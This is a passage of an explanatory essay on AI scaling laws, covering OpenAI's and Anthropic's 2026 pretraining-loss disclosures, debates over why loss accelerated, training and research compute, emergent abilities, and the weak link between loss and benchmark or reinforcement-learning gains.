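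If data has driven most of the recent gains, the supply of text matters. Developers can filter a fixed collection only so far, and Patel and Han did not test whether AI-written text can extend it. But they cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many data improvements are easy to find by trial and error, which automated researchers could do quickly.

### OpenAI's loss record

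All of these estimates rely on public models. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its own models since GPT-3.5, measured on unseen text from its codebase. In the post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use pretraining loss as a common measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer models have gone below 0.8. At a loss of 0.91, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40%.

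Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. With steady growth in compute, a scaling law predicts that the loss will fall more slowly over time, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same percentage of a shrinking loss.

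One possible cause is faster research, perhaps because AI now does part of it. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so the largest effect of this kind would still be to come.

Another possible cause is a delay in scaling up pretraining. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and that steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and used compute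 it already had, which would be a hardware overhang inside one company. gw considers this the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

As a rough check, if Kaplan's exponent applied to this code and OpenAI had quadrupled its training compute every year, the loss would have fallen by nearly 7% a year, or about 0.06. METR's earlier slope is about a third of that, and its later slope is more than twice that. The average from late 2022 to late 2026 is a little under 0.05. A delay followed by a recovery could explain these numbers without unusually fast research. But Kaplan's exponent comes from web text, and better methods should have lowered the loss further. The flat years are also ambiguous, because a developer can use a more efficient method to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model.

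The change in slope could also be partly a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI acknowledges it has little unseen text to test on. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. A tokenizer that divides text into fewer, longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. That could hide progress around 2024, but it would not explain a steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of AI capability show no similar break.

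Evidence from a second company makes it less likely that a fault in OpenAI's test set explains the whole fall. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that the curve includes three unreleased models and that the loss drops sharply for the latest, from November. That drop comes from only one model, so it doesn't establish a trend.

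OpenAI's chart plots loss against time rather than training compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether loss fell because of ordinary scaling or because methods or data improved. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. On that plot, the newer models would lie on the old curve at higher compute if the fall came from ordinary scaling, and below the curve if methods or data had improved.

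### Training compute and research compute

Anthropic has disclosed a little about training compute, which OpenAI's chart leaves out. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-author of the 2020 paper and a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some used considerably less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He credited much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much.

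Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than three times as much training compute as Llama 3.1-405B, an openly available model that Meta released in 2024 and trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute had quadrupled each year, they would have used about 16 times as much. Growth in training compute can therefore explain only a small part of these models' improvement.

However, the word "most" leaves room for larger models. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement is consistent with higher figures for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. Developers can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so a Claude model with a modest training run may owe some of its ability to a model trained with much more compute. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified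 that the figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is rewarded for good answers. If so, Anthropic did not simply move the compute from pretraining to that stage.

McCandlish also said that compute remains an essential foundation for AI research. The relevant quantity here is all the compute a company uses, and the final training run may be a small part of it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) estimates that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending is almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Using chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour, roughly the figures for an Nvidia H100, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, less than 2% of the quarter's spending. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments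 and other training.

The experiments matter most for the dispute because researchers use them to find and test better algorithms. If progress in algorithms depends on large experiments, much of the gain that McCandlish credits to algorithms also came from compute used for research rather than training. Estimates based on training runs leave out this contribution. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the allocation of compute as one of three measures that the company shares to help the public track progress. Even with a full breakdown, researchers would need to know how much slower the work would go with fewer chips. Epoch AI lists the strength of such compute bottlenecks among the large open problems.

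## Can scaling laws predict new capabilities?

Most of the estimates above measure progress by loss or by average scores on fairly easy tests, so they don't show whether anyone can predict what a larger model will be able to do. Developers have predicted loss well, but have had mixed success predicting scores on existing tests. Nobody has a working method for predicting when an ability that no one has measured will appear.

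### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known forecasts are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, researchers used the curve to predict its final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training text, and the prediction was very close.

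This is compatible with Mlodozeniec and Frei's finding that equally good fits can give estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differ more than tenfold. At Chinchilla's scale, the curve is so flat that a tenfold error in compute corresponds to an error of only about 3% in loss.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which a model's code must pass a series of checks. It extrapolated from models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, assuming that the average of −ln(pass rate) falls as a power law in compute. The method covers only problems that the small models sometimes solve, since a pass rate of zero has no finite logarithm. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for one group, where the forecast was accurate, and reported that its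 forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

The report also describes a misleading trend. In one test, models must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, when the outcome suggests the opposite. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

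*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In the GPT-3 family, scores on short arithmetic problems stayed near zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute and then rose sharply. On MMLU, models below about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while the largest did much better.

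Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. When Schaeffer and his coauthors gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, GPT-3's improvement looked gradual instead of sudden.

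Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If a model has to produce a ten-token answer and its errors are independent, raising its per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the average number of correct tokens only from 8 to 9.5, but increases the share of fully correct answers from about 11% to 60%. On a test that gives credit only for fully correct answers, scores would stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply.

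The reply explains the shape of the curve better than its timing. To predict when exact answers will become common, a forecaster must still think of the task in advance and know how accuracy per token will grow on it. Exact scoring is also often appropriate, because a proof with one false step is invalid and a program with one wrong token may not run. Wei and colleagues had already mentioned scoring as a possible cause of the jumps, but some jumps remain when the scoring changes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this literature, concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but don't remove it.

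### Does lower loss bring better scores?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had used loss to predict the average error over a selection of tasks. The paper checked whether, as loss fell, each test's scores followed a simple curve that a forecaster could extend to larger models. On 18 tests (39%), they did. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

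The relationship between loss and test performance also depends on the text used to measure loss. Gadre's group trained models on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of a passage. When loss was measured on computer code instead, the C4 models looked much better at the same loss. On another test, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

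Lourie and colleagues compared ten tests that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups' setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

These models were small, with at most a billion parameters in the second group's case, and small models often do little better than guessing on hard tests. Some of the missing trends might appear over a wider range of losses. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the trend was visible only in the study whose models covered a wider range. The 39% is therefore a poor guide to how often forecasts for large models would fail, but it shows that a good forecast on one test is weak evidence that the next will be good.

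Forecasts for somewhat larger models have done better. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used a series of small models, trained with about 1% of the compute used for two target models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. It predicted each target's loss on the answers to a test, then converted that loss into accuracy. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy on four of eight tests and off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. Scores on those other four tests also varied a good deal between neighbouring checkpoints in the same training run, so part of the error was noise.

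Loss seems to be a good guide to a model's ability when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that, in that case, models with equal loss have about equal ability, even if their size, architecture or tokenizer differs. But developers keep changing the text, and Patel and Han, based on their experiment, attribute most of the efficiency gains since 2019 to better text. So that condition doesn't hold for the kind of improvement that may have mattered most.

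### Why later training weakens the link

A scaling law for pretraining describes the loss of the base model, the model as it is when pretraining ends. That loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that developers apply afterward, or the long chain of reasoning that many models write out before they answer. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI acknowledges in its post on its loss record that such reasoning does not lower the loss.

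Jared Kaplan made this an objection to OpenAI's proposal that developers use loss to help set common limits on AI development. His December 2026 article compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
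| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable because each company uses its own test text. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. That gap is roughly as large as the one between o3 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 and scored 169.9. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3, even though its loss was clearly lower.

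GPT-4.5 is also evidence that loss predicts capability. It had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, and both models answered without a long chain of reasoning. Loss may predict how models rank well only when their later training is similar.

The same problem affects forecasts of the overall pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on its index to April 2024, in a period when OpenAI's loss barely changed. Anyone who watched only the loss would have missed it. In 2026, by contrast, Cotra and Denain measured an acceleration in loss that did not appear in broad capability indices.

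Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The fourth measure, which uses unusual machine-learning problems and allows five attempts but no outside tools, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

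### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

If pretraining laws miss the later stages, researchers can try to fit laws to those stages directly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this with more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, mostly on mathematics problems. They described the share of problems solved, R, as an S-shaped function of the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C:

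R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. B was about 2 in their best method, so a run makes 80% of its gain by twice C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid, leaving almost nothing to gain from more compute.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The run followed the forecast closely. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated much further, since this one only doubles the compute and stays with one model. Each curve also applies to only one method and one set of problems. A developer can't use it to predict the ceiling for a new base model, and Khatri and colleagues leave a law that covers both stages to future work.

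The ceiling depends on the method. In one comparison, doing part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while many other popular changes mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. The base model also matters. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

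Khatri and colleagues made their forecasts for held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. When they used small batches, progress on other benchmarks stalled early even though the score on the held-out problems kept rising. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. The accuracy of fitted curves also varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

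### Compute used at answer time

A model can also use more compute on each answer, by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. In a Sequoia Capital podcast, Noam Brown and two OpenAI colleagues discuss the discovery of strong scaling laws for this kind of compute during work on o1. OpenAI's 2024 o1 announcement showed accuracy on a mathematics competition rising steadily with the logarithm of answer-time compute. The chart's compute axis had no numbers, so outsiders could not fit a scaling law to the results.

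Repeated attempts are easier to analyse. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in N independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1%, a hundred tries give a 63% chance. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the correct answer among them.

Even this simple law is hard to apply to a whole test. On a planning task called BoxNet, the base Qwen model that Cheng and colleagues tested succeeded 3.8% of the time on one try and solved 34% of the problems within 1,024 tries. If every problem had a 3.8% chance, that many tries would have solved nearly all of them, so most of the problems must have had a far lower chance, possibly zero. A forecaster needs the success rate for each problem, but very low rates are hard to measure, as OpenAI found with HumanEval.

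Scaling laws for reinforcement learning and answer-time compute can predict the score itself on known tasks, which a pretraining law can't. So far, researchers have publicly tested these laws over much shorter ranges than pretraining laws, and the laws need some initial success on a task to extrapolate from.

### The case for loss

Pachocki regards pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it. A model that predicts a very large and varied body of text must have learned a lot about what the text describes. On this view, loss is the best single guide to underlying intelligence, even if it is a poor guide to how well a finished product uses that intelligence. According to 机器之心's summary of his reasons, loss covers many abilities with one number and saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement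 learning starts, so they might be able to use it to anticipate abilities that nobody has tested for yet.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning may mostly make a model choose more reliably among things it could already do. Cheng and colleagues compared how the Qwen model approached 240 questions before and after this training. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Only 12.7% of the trained model's answers took an approach that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question, and some of those approaches might have appeared in a larger sample of the base model's answers.

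Anthropic's recent models also support Pachocki's view. 机器之心 gives loss and index scores for seven models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. As the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225, the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3, and only one model, an unreleased one from August, was out of order. Anthropic was probably improving its later training over the same months, so the lower loss may not explain the whole rise. Raschka also finds it striking how well loss still matches the performance users perceive.

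Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he doubts that it would work as a limit, partly because a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of a run.

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also wrote in the post that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that developers should expect further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. At a loss of 0.76, a model typically gives the right token a probability of 47%, compared with 40% for GPT-4. At 0.68 to 0.70, the probability would be about 50%. Those percentages don't indicate that a model can produce groundbreaking mathematics, or which capabilities will come next. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI researcher Eliezer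 Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

The forecast will be testable soon. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761. If released models keep improving at the rate METR measured from February 2026, they will reach 0.70 around April 2027. But the forecast does not name an ability, so it is of little help to anyone who has to prepare for a particular one.

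### Consequences for each side

The view that compute drives progress depends on lower loss leading to greater ability. This link is fairly reliable among models with the same training text and similar later training, so a developer who buys more compute can expect a generally stronger model, but can't expect to know which new abilities it will have. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 also shows that a model can improve greatly with almost no change in loss. Compute still contributed to that jump. Khatri and colleagues note that compute for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, though it took a new method to make that compute worth buying.

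Compute-equivalent gains calculated from pretraining loss leave out improvements from reinforcement learning and from better reasoning at answer time, so they probably understate recent progress in algorithms. Ord's argument from the small exponents is also weaker, because a model's abilities can improve a great deal while its loss stays the same.

Training after pretraining can also create a hardware overhang. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, needed only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A company with a strong base model could therefore apply a better reinforcement learning method on the chips it already has, and its pretraining loss would not predict the result.
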